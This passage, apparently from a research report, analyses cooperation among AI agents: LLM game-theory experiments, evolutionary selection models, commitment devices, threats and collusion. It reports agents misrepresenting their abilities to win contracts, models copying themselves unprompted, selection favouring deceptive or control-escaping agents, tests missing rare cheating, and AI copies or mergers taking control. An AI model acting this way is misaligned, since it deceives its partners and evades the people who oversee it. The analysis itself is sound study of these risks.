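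- The Prisoner's Dilemma had exactly the payoffs of the pallet swap.
- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both get the lower price if they agree. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets $2 more than the lower price and the dearer one gets $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge $2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put another $4 into a business that quadruples it, and the business owner decides whether to share the proceeds.
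- The public goods game was a three-player version of the one that Shi and colleagues used, with a single choice of whether to pay into the pool.

In theory, all four mechanisms can solve these dilemmas. The researchers proved that mediation and contracts can each make any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough and agents can see the full history, which for reputation includes the records of their partners' partners. When reputation is based only on a partner's own record, or histories are cut off after a few rounds, as they were in the experiment, they proved only that the outcome can be a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

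In the experiment's repetition and reputation conditions, agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. In the mediation and contract conditions, each agent proposed a mediator's rule or a contract, and they all voted on the proposals. They then played with the winning proposal, though each agent could still refuse to use it. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, with three runs of each combination of players.

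In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which higher-earning models gain population share.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
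| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation (partners' partners too) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts came first on average largely because of the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they did only as well as mediation, and in the trust game repetition did best. Selection removed most of the differences between repetition, mediation and contracts. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, but once selection had made such models rare, mediation did as well as contracts. The effect of selection on reputation could not be calculated because partners changed in every round.

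In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate, but under reputation an agent has to interpret a record of past rounds. Several results fit this explanation. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in 58 per cent of the models' reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Adding information about partners' partners lowered the score, although in theory it helps agents tell justified defections from unjustified ones. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

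Tewolde cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism, so a different version of reputation might do better. In *CoopEval* the agents saw only histories of past behaviour and had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents received messages in ordinary language, and most models cooperated in well over half of their dealings. Mediation and contracts may have succeeded partly because of the vote on proposals, since one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did.

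Contracts and mediation also had an advantage they wouldn't have in a real market. The experiment's software applied every contract and mediator's rule correctly, so *q* was 1 and *f* was 0. No evaluator took bribes, and nobody lied about who had cooperated. The scores show that models can write and accept useful agreements, but the experiment didn't test how well those agreements would survive disputes.

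A high average can also hide losses by individual models. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 each player gets when everyone defects, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These figures are very uncertain because there were only three runs and the results varied greatly between them. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

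Contracts may also confuse weaker models. In a simpler fifth game, where players need only coordinate on the better of two equilibria, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did worse with contracts than with any other mechanism. Chan and colleagues had expected something like this, and suggested that commitment devices would be most useful once agents could negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

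Tewolde cites two studies from 2025 in which better reasoning was associated with less cooperation. Li and Shirado observed in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that models optimised for reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning models became free riders in repeated public goods games.

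The results for newer models in *CoopEval* only partly support this. Without a mechanism, the reasoning models defected almost every time, but so did Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning. Gemini scored 0.085 with reasoning and 0.133 without it, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in the results. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *CoopEval* speculates that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models, so that both kinds learn the same habits.

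GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation was not clearly a sign of goodwill. The other models were following their instructions when they defected, since defection earns more points in a game played once with no mechanism. Stronger models have since overtaken all six and might behave differently.

Reasoning made little difference under mediation, where Gemini scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.853 without it. Among the models that explained their decisions, the most common reasons for cooperating were their own payoff and the game's equilibrium, and they rarely mentioned fairness or social norms. Agents that cooperate for these reasons will probably stop once the contract or mediator no longer makes cooperation in their interest.

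## What selection against unreliable agents requires

Deposits, contracts and mediators change what an agent gains from its next promise. If agents that break their word also earn less over time, and the people who deploy them respond to those earnings, such agents should become rarer. The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that this selection will happen, but it works only under certain conditions.

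In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires a living thing. Members of a population must differ, copies must resemble their originals, and some members must leave more copies than others. Pilgrim and colleagues call these conditions variation, heredity and differential propagation.

| Condition | What it means for AI agents |
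|---|---|
| Variation | Agents differ in their models, instructions, tools and principals |
| Heredity | A copied set of instructions, a copy of a model's weights or a new model from the same training methods resembles the original |
| Differential propagation | Some agents win customers and operators copy them, while developers retrain or withdraw others |

Selection among AI agents works mainly through the decisions of buyers, operators and developers, because an agent that earns little disappears only when somebody stops using it. How closely a new agent resembles the one it came from also varies a lot. A copy of a model has the same weights, but a developer's next model may behave quite differently from the last one.

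### Natural selection or breeding

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems already evolve in this sense. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would lead AI systems to meet Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) add in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that natural selection often favours selfish traits, meaning traits that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense.

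Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, summarise one of Hendrycks's arguments that an AI system without firm moral constraints should outcompete one that has them, because it can behave well whenever that is useful and still take profitable actions the other has ruled out. In the pallet swap, an agent that is free to cheat would seem to do at least as well as one that isn't. Ao and Wu reply that a constraint also changes how others act. If A can see that B cannot cheat, A may ship when it otherwise would not.

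In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, humans decide which systems are fit and control their reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. An example is Tierra, a closed digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception appeared there although nobody had selected for them.

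The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar distinction, between domesticated AI and AI that has "gone feral". They all agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions produce more offspring, as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that the system's human designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

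Müller and colleagues also argue that the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk, which didn't help the cows escape, but developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which could help them escape. And no single breeder controls models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry answers that chess programs became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. He adds that thousands of independent breeders, each with different tastes, produced the many dog breeds.

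The dispute continued in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, which would allow a shift from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds so that a regulator can tell when a system has crossed from one to the other. They would assess the whole system around a model, because a model that can't evolve alone might evolve as part of a larger system of agents.

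Breeding by humans could remove unreliable agents too, so the hopeful argument doesn't need agents to evolve in the wild. The result depends on what the breeders want. Boudry accepts that people with bad intentions can breed AI systems for harmful purposes, but argues that companies, regulators and consumers all press for systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative. Such pressure favours agents that serve their own principals well. If B cheats A, B's firm earns 3 instead of 2, and B may have followed its instructions perfectly. Domestication therefore produces agents that keep their word to strangers only if principals lose by employing agents that don't.

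### How often agents must detect a cheat

A simple model illustrates when principals would lose, though it doesn't describe any real market. In a large population, a share *x* of agents are reliable, and agents meet at random for a single swap with the usual payoffs. Unreliable agents always keep their pallets. Reliable agents ship unless they recognise their partner as unreliable. They recognise an unreliable partner with probability *d*, the detection rate.

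Two reliable agents earn 2 each. A reliable agent that meets an unreliable one earns 1 if it detects the cheat and 0 if it doesn't, or *d* on average. Its overall average is

2*x* + (1 − *x*)*d*.

An unreliable agent that meets a reliable one earns 1 if its partner detects it and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2*d*. It earns 1 from another unreliable agent, so its overall average is

*x*(3 − 2*d*) + (1 − *x*).

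Reliable agents earn more when

*d*(1 + *x*) > 1.

Detection has to offset the payoff of 1 that any agent gains by keeping its pallet. It saves a reliable agent from losing 1 to a cheat, and it prevents a cheat from gaining 2 from a reliable partner. The second effect is larger, and it occurs more often when reliable agents are common, so reliability becomes easier to sustain as it spreads.

| Detection rate | Share of reliable agents needed for reliability to spread |
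|---|---|
| 0.5 | It never spreads |
| 0.6 | More than 67% |
| 0.8 | More than 25% |
| 0.9 | More than 11% |
| 1 | Any share |

Replicator dynamics turns these earnings into growth. The share of reliable agents changes at a rate of

*x*(1 − *x*)[*d*(1 + *x*) − 1],

so it rises above the threshold and falls below it. With a detection rate of 0.8, a population that is 30 per cent reliable gradually becomes fully reliable, while one that is 20 per cent reliable ends with no reliable agents at all. The change is slow near the threshold. If each type's numbers grow in proportion to its earnings, a population that starts at 30 per cent reaches only 30.7 per cent in the next generation, whereas one that starts at 50 per cent reaches about 54.

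A few reliable agents could still spread among many cheats if they dealt with one another more often than chance would produce, for example on a platform that admits only certified agents. With a detection rate of 0.8, reliability can spread even when it is very rare if agents have more than one in six of their dealings with their own type and the rest with partners chosen at random. With a detection rate of 0.5, they need more than one in three, so dealing more often with their own type can make up for poor detection.

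### False alarms and the freedom to leave

The model assumes that reliable agents never mistake one another for cheats. If each does so with probability *f*, and then keeps its pallet, the condition becomes

*d* + *x*(*d* − *f*) > 1.

With a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, reliable agents must make up a third of the population, instead of a quarter, before their share grows. With a detection rate of 0.6 and the same false-alarm rate, their share can't grow, whatever its starting size. Making agents more suspicious isn't enough to solve this, because they would raise more false alarms as well as detect more cheats.

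The model also requires every pair that meets to go through with the deal. In practice, an agent that detects a cheat could refuse and look for another partner. The effect of this freedom on reliable agents depends on what happens to the agents they refuse. The next table assumes that searching doesn't reduce an agent's payoff and that the mix of agents looking for partners stays the same.

| Detection rate | No second search | Both agents search again | Only the agent that refused searches again |
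|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Above 67% | Never | Above 47% |
| 0.8 | Above 25% | Between 19% and 81% | Above 19% |
| 0.9 | Above 11% | Between 9% and 91% | Above 9% |

Each cell gives the share of reliable agents at which reliability spreads. If both agents can search again after a refusal, a cheat tries one partner after another until somebody fails to detect it. When nearly everyone is reliable, the cheat eventually earns 3 every time. With a detection rate of 0.8, the population then settles at about 81 per cent reliable, and cheats never disappear. They would disappear if a refused cheat lost its chance to trade that evening, as might happen if the refusing agent warned others. An identity reset would restore that chance.

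### From a broken promise to a rarer agent

The model leaves out several steps between an agent breaking a promise and agents like it becoming rarer. First, somebody must notice the failure. In the swap, A notices that no pallet has arrived, but B's firm may never hear of it, and other firms learn of it only if A tells them. A failure that nobody can recognise, such as a superficial market report, has no effect on selection.

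Selection must act on the causes of unreliability that copies inherit. Suppose agents keep 80 per cent of their promises on average, and operators copy only a group that kept 90 per cent. If all the differences between agents came from features that operators copy, the new agents would also keep 90 per cent. But some agents have better records only because they had easier tasks or more reliable partners. If inherited features account for 30 per cent of the variation, the formula that animal breeders use predicts that the new agents will retain 30 per cent of the 10-point advantage, and so keep 83 per cent of their promises.

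Operators can also blame the wrong feature. If B cheated because of its instructions, its firm might replace the model and give the new one the same instructions. The firm would then have removed a model that might have been reliable and kept the instructions that caused the cheating.

Cheats must also lose business early enough that cheating earns less than reliability. Suppose a cheat expects *N* swaps in its working life. It earns 3 per swap for the first *n*, before word spreads, and 1 per swap after that, when nobody ships to it. Its total is *N* + 2*n*, compared with 2*N* for a reliable agent with reliable partners. Cheating is less profitable only if word spreads before the cheat is halfway through its swaps.

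Copying makes the delay more serious. If unreliable agents start at 5 per cent of a population that can't yet detect them, and each type's numbers grow in proportion to its earnings, they reach about 24 per cent after four rounds of copying. An operator that copies its most profitable agents every week could reach that share within a month, which is less time than a legal complaint would take.

### A market that charged for mistakes and one that didn't

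Pilgrim and colleagues created a small market where selection acted on AI agents. Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered a question such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. They started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token, or short piece of text, that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude write a variation of its instructions for the replacement. The agents never learned the payment rules or received feedback, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

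| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy ended significantly higher with fines, and significantly lower with token charges, than it did with random replacement, which controls for the effects of rewriting alone. Selection therefore affected accuracy in both markets, but rewriting may account for a good part of the rise from 37 to 94 per cent.

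The first market met all the requirements for selection. It detected every mistake, and new agents inherited the instructions that affected accuracy. A right answer earned an agent 100 and a wrong one cost it 400 after the payment, so an agent needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy, the average agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

Selection was also strong in the second market. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from one founder. But selection favoured agents that wrote less, and these usually made more mistakes because they didn't work through the calculation. No rule rewarded wrong answers, yet the market produced agents with instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". A market that rewards agents only for low cost could make promises less reliable in the same way, even if nobody wants that.

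The experiment shows that selection can change how dependable agents are within 25 rounds, but not that real customers would impose the fines. It studied inability rather than bad faith, and the agents made no deals with one another. The researchers also tuned some settings in a pilot and tested only one model.

Some evidence suggests that AI customers might not choose sellers by quality. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents shop for people, every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The models in use now are newer and may compare offers more carefully. But if buyers choose by speed, a seller that takes time to check its work will lose business to one that doesn't, much as in the market that charged for tokens.

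### Making new partners start slowly

Agents with no shared record of past conduct could make every new relationship unrewarding at first. A cheat that moves from partner to partner would then spend much of its time in that unrewarding stage. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies when this would work in an evolving population.

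In the model, each agent has a fixed plan for when to cooperate and when to defect. Two agents follow their plans together until their actions differ, and then both start again from the first step. The last action in a plan repeats for as long as the relationship continues.

Suppose the plan is to keep the pallets in the first swap and ship from then on. With the swap's payoffs, a cheat that also keeps its pallet in the second swap earns 1 and then 3 before the relationship restarts. That averages 2, the same as an agent that sticks to the plan. If the plan is to keep the pallets twice before shipping, the cheat earns 1, 1 and 3, an average of about 1.67, so patient agents do better by sticking to the plan. Russell and colleagues call the early stage a "hazing period". It resembles the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model, but doesn't require anyone to know who is new to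 the market.

Which plan takes over also depends on the starting mix. If plans have only three steps and agents value each swap at 90 per cent of the one before it, the only stable plans under the swap's payoffs are always defecting and defecting twice before cooperating for good. Permanent defectors take over if there are initially more than 71 of them for every 100 agents with the second plan. Otherwise the second plan takes over.

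Russell and colleagues proved that as plans get longer and agents more patient, the proportion of starting populations that end in permanent defection shrinks towards zero. Mistakes limit this result, because a relationship sometimes restarts even though both agents followed the plan. With the swap's payoffs, cooperation can survive only if this happens less than half the time. At a rate of 10 per cent, up to 11 per cent of starting populations could end in permanent defection under their formula, however long the plans are.

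Selection also tends to produce more hazing than necessary. In simulations with seven-step plans, the population was more likely to settle on a plan with a long hazing period than on the most profitable one. A plan that cooperates early does badly while many others are still defecting. Agents that keep their word may therefore prevail but still lose some of the gains from trade to mutual suspicion.

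Detection is easy in the model because both agents always see whether their actions differed. Agents in the model also have no reason to behave well beyond the hazing period and then cheat when a larger order arrives.

### Selection for looking reliable

Partners can respond only to unreliability they detect, so selection may favour cheats that are harder to detect. In the next example, the population contains two kinds of cheat, and both pass their habits on to their copies.

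| Type | Share of population | Detection rate | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | 80% | – | 1.73 |
| Obvious cheats | 10% | 0.9 | 1.16 |
| Subtle cheats | 10% | 0.4 | 1.96 |

Cheats earn 1.56 on average, less than reliable agents, so the total number of broken promises would fall at first. But the subtle cheats earn more than anyone else. Once the obvious cheats have gone, the average detection rate is only 0.4, and at that rate the share of reliable agents shrinks, however large it is. Early success in removing bad agents is therefore weak evidence that the remaining ones are reliable.

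Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research applies this comparison to AI in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026). It warns that selection will most strongly favour traits that help systems escape control over their reproduction, unless that control is perfect.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that this describes current models. A moth's misleading wing pattern spreads because it helps the moth survive, but a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He argues in his earlier essay that developers respond to deceptive behaviour by training against it in the next release. He also thinks that much apparent deception is a model continuing the kind of story it has been given.

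His account fits a chatbot better than a trading agent. If an operator copies the agents that earn most, and some of them earn more by misleading partners, the spread of those agents depends on deception, even if neither agent nor operator intends it. Developers also can't train against deception they don't discover. Müller and colleagues similarly argue that breeders of complex AI systems can judge only outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent cheats in one swap in a thousand, an evaluator who watches 200 swaps has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it cheat. Boudry grants that judging by appearances carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders judged that way for millennia.

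Pilgrim and colleagues describe two experiments that support the objection. Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. El and Zou found that models trained to compete for an audience's approval behaved more harmfully. Both experiments show that competition for customers can reward misleading claims, but neither shows selection between agents, because the agents changed themselves in the first and training changed them in the second.

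Economists have studied the same problem in people. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience could benefit its owner if others could see signs of it. But selfish people gain by imitating any sign that others trust, which makes the sign less informative. Robson and Samuelson suggested this could lead to an endless cycle of new signs and new imitators. Unreliable AI agents can easily copy politeness, long explanations and claims of honesty.

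A sign of reliability is harder to fake if an agent can display it only by accepting a real restriction. Examples include a deposit and proof that the shipping order is controlled by a program that can't cheat. Even a selfish principal makes its agent reliable for that deal if it adopts such a program. This would meet the fifth premise, but only for the promises that the restriction covers.

### Safeguards that weaken what they protect

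Checking a partner takes effort, and the effort seems wasted when nearly everyone is reliable. Return to the detection model and let each check cost an agent *k*. A reliable agent that checks earns *d* instead of 0 when it meets a cheat, so checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − *x*)*d* > *k*.

With a detection rate of 0.8 and a cost of 0.05, checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 6 per cent of agents are unreliable. If the cost is 0.2, that threshold rises to a quarter. Below the threshold, agents that trust everybody earn more than agents that check. As the trusting agents spread, a smaller share of cheats is caught, and cheats can return. Selection driven by private checking can therefore keep cheats rare without eliminating them.

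In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem between AI developers and users. In their model, a developer can save money by supplying an unsafe system, and users choose whether to adopt the developer's system and how often to monitor it. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring.

Suppose a developer earns 4 per round, for up to ten rounds, from each user who adopts its system, and making the system safe costs 1 per user per round. A safe developer earns 3 per round from each user. An unsafe one earns 4 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.4 over the ten rounds from a user who checks and leaves after the first. Without penalties, safety is more profitable if at least 28 per cent of users check and the rest never do. But once every system is safe, users who check spend resources on checking and get the same safety as those who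 don't, so fewer tend to check.

Bashir and colleagues found three possible long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe systems, adopt unsafe systems, or adopt safe ones. Users adopt safe systems when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the cost of safety and they can afford to check at least occasionally. In one of the model's strategies, users check every time until a developer has behaved well for several rounds, then only occasionally. For agents that trade with one another, cheap occasional checks may similarly matter more than a thorough inspection at the start.

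Ao and Wu describe a deeper kind of erosion, in people's wish to cooperate. Their model contains selfish people and conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but don't want others to exploit them. Nobody can see another person's type. Everyone chooses either a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or an unconstrained AI to act for them, and others can see this choice before they act.

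Take the swap's payoffs, and let conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 2 more than its material payoff. Without moral AI, they ship only if they make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40 per cent, everyone keeps their pallets and earns 1. When moral AI becomes available, half of the conditional cooperators adopt it. Other conditional cooperators see that these agents are certain to ship, and ship in return. The material payoffs are then:

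| Group | Share of population | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with moral AI | 20% | 0.8 |
| Conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI | 20% | 1.2 |
| Selfish people | 60% | 1.4 |

The population earns more than before, but conditional cooperators still average 1, so selfish people get the entire gain. People who adopt moral AI accept lower earnings because they value cooperation for its own sake. If preferences that earn more become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls to 25 per cent. At that point nobody wants moral AI, and fewer cooperative people remain than at the start.

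Weaker visibility reduces the damage. If people can see each other's choice of AI only 80 per cent of the time, the decline stops at 31 per cent. A small flaw in the constraint increases the damage. If moral AI lets its user cheat 10 per cent of the time, it becomes slightly more attractive, so people use it for longer and the decline continues to just under 24 per cent.

The right to refuse a partner can prevent the decline. If everyone else chooses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, a selfish person must choose it too, and everyone earns 2. Ao and Wu show that this is an equilibrium, but there are other equilibria in which selfish people still earn more. Their result doesn't determine which equilibrium a population would reach.

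The model is about human preferences, which may change far more slowly than AI technology. Ao and Wu present no data on whether these preferences are changing. A similar process could affect firms sooner. If firms that deploy always-cooperative agents earn less than firms that exploit them, competition might drive out the first group without changing anyone's preferences.

In both cases the harm comes from making an unconditional promise. A moral AI ships even to a partner that is free to cheat, whereas an agent with a reciprocal commitment ships only if its partner will too. If agents made reciprocal commitments, selfish people could gain from trade only by binding themselves as well. But such commitments require agents to verify each other's constraints, which current forms of disclosure don't allow. Ao and Wu give the example of Agent2Agent, a communication protocol that requires each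 agent to publish a card with its identity, provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do.

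## Unequal power, threats and collusion

Even an agent that can prove it is bound will accept a constraint only if it needs something from the others. In the pallet swap both firms do, because neither can get the other's pallet unless the other agrees. But suppose A could break into the warehouse's order system and redirect B's pallet to itself, at a cost of *k*. A would then have both pallets, for a net gain of 3 − *k*, compared with 2 from an honest swap. If *k* is less than 1, A has no reason to make a promise.

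### What a stronger agent has to lose

A stronger agent has less reason to keep its word even if it can't steal. In repeated dealing, a cheat loses because it earns only 1 per swap once its partner stops shipping. Suppose A is a large firm that can earn *o* per swap without B, perhaps by making the components itself. If *w* is again the probability of another swap, A does at least as well by keeping its word when

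*w* ≥ 1/(3 − *o*).

When *o* is 1, the threshold is one half, as before. It rises to two thirds when *o* is 1.5, and to 91 per cent when *o* is 1.9, although A still gains from every honest swap. B can work this out too, so A may lose some trade because of its strength.

Differences in skill have a similar effect. Leskelä points out that an agent may be able to hide its intentions from a less competent partner, which makes commitments less credible in general.

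Millidge relies on coalitions to restrain strong agents. Suppose one agent has strength 5 and nine others have strength 1 each. The strong agent can defeat any one of the others, but not all nine together. If somebody builds an AI system with the goal of turning everything into paperclips, Millidge expects the other agents to have a strong incentive to band together and stop it.

Such a coalition also depends on promises. Each member would prefer to let the others fight, and the strong agent can offer some of them a better deal. If three of the nine change sides, the strong agent's group has a strength of 8 against 6. So the first premise of the hopeful argument partly depends on the second, because weak agents can make a strong one need them only if they can trust one another.

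### Copies and merged agents

Copying can upset this balance. One commenter on Millidge's talk noted that an AI system that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, which can pursue more resources. Millidge argues that human empires stopped growing largely because rulers had to rely on other people. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would seize the throne. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

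Separate agents might also merge. Another commenter gave the example of a large system that wants paperclips and a small one that wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power. They could become one system that weights paperclips at 99 per cent and staples at 1 per cent, and both might do better than if they stayed apart. They would no longer need to make promises to each other, but everyone else would face a larger and more powerful party. Millidge accepts that this process could end with a single system in control.

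Merging might not permanently remove the problem of trust. Part of a merged system could start to pursue its own growth, which Millidge compares to a cancer. Copies sent to distant places could also diverge because they could not communicate quickly enough to stay alike.

### Whether humans would be included

Several of Millidge's critics accept that AI systems might cooperate with one another but doubt that they would cooperate with humans. One critic could imagine an economy of machines with its own trust, reputations and coalitions, but compared it to a world that contained only corporations, which would be dead even though contracts are useful. Another observed that human cooperation developed between people of similar power, and that the way humans have treated other animals is not encouraging.

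A further objection is that cooperation is fragile when an agent cooperates only because doing so is useful to it. The agent could drop its allies as easily as people drop an old appointment calendar when they see that another would serve them better. A friend who cared about those allies would not drop them so easily.

In the discussion, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce good results. He still thinks cooperation may be a common outcome, but conceded that this cooperation doesn't have to involve humans or lead to values they would recognise as good. In his talk, he suggested giving as many AI systems as possible overlapping values that favour humans, and connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part at machine speed. He described these as preliminary thoughts and said he had no good answers.

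Humans currently have a stronger position than this debate suggests, because principals own or rent the hardware and decide which agents run. The agents' reliability toward one another does not preserve that position. If the agents came to need little from humans, humans would be in B's place in the calculation above, facing a partner with almost nothing to lose.

### The same device can enforce a threat

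A deposit can make a threat believable, just as it can a promise. Suppose A can damage B's warehouse, which would cost B 1.5 and A 0.5. A demands B's pallet for nothing. The threat is empty, because once B has refused, attacking would cost A 0.5 and gain it nothing. But suppose A leaves a deposit of 1 that it will lose if B refuses and A doesn't attack. Backing down would then cost A more than attacking. B gets 0 by giving in and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by refusing, so it gives in. A ends up with both pallets without breaking its word.

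Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays and works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring them. They also describe Perimeter, a Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters an attack because it is hard to stop, which also makes a false alarm more dangerous. A human who can intervene makes the system safer but its threat less credible, so a government or firm that wants to deter others has a reason to remove the human.

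Commitments can protect against threats too. If B could visibly bind itself never to give in, A would gain nothing by threatening it. Reputation may also favour promises over threats more than binding devices do. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent that wants to be known for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself must take those losses and also escape punishment.

### The race to commit

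In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees it, B gets −9 by driving straight and 1 by swerving, so B swerves and A gets 5. The first driver to commit visibly therefore wins.

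Now suppose that each driver must decide whether to commit before it can see what the other has done. If only one commits, the other sees this in time and swerves. If neither commits, both swerve. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing earns

−9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*,

and waiting earns

1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

Committing is better for a driver when *p*, the chance that the other driver commits, is below one sixth. If each expected the other to wait, both would commit, so both waiting is not an equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits one time in six and they crash one time in 36. Each driver's average payoff is about 2.67, less than the 3 each would get if both always waited.

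Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this pressure could push AI systems to commit before they had thought carefully. In one of his examples, two systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each later sees the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war even though neither has broken its word. Kokotajlo considered the objection that intelligent systems would see this coming, and replied that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner. He was not certain that the problem would be big.

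### Making the race less dangerous

Some proposals reduce the harm when commitments clash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that each side choose its demand before looking at the other's and commit to a graduated punishment. Suppose each side demands *d* per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 100 − *d* per cent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls below *d*. Each then ends up with 200 − 3*d* per cent of the pie, which is 47 per cent if both demand 51 but only 20 per cent if both demand 60.

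The extra punishment is meant to stop a side from demanding 70 per cent at no risk, in the hope that the other will ask for 30. But the post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might still gain by yielding to an opponent that had committed to a rigid ultimatum without expecting anyone to yield, so such ultimatums could still win. The author now claims only that the scheme may keep small clashes from becoming disasters.

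Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead use a safe Pareto improvement, which makes both players better off however they would have played the original game. They give B the extra option of conceding, which earns A 8 and B nothing. B would never concede without an agreement, because swerving always earns it more. But the players can agree in advance to use this option and share the 8. The players then play Chicken with tokens, and the agreement turns each result into real actions and payments.

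| Result | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

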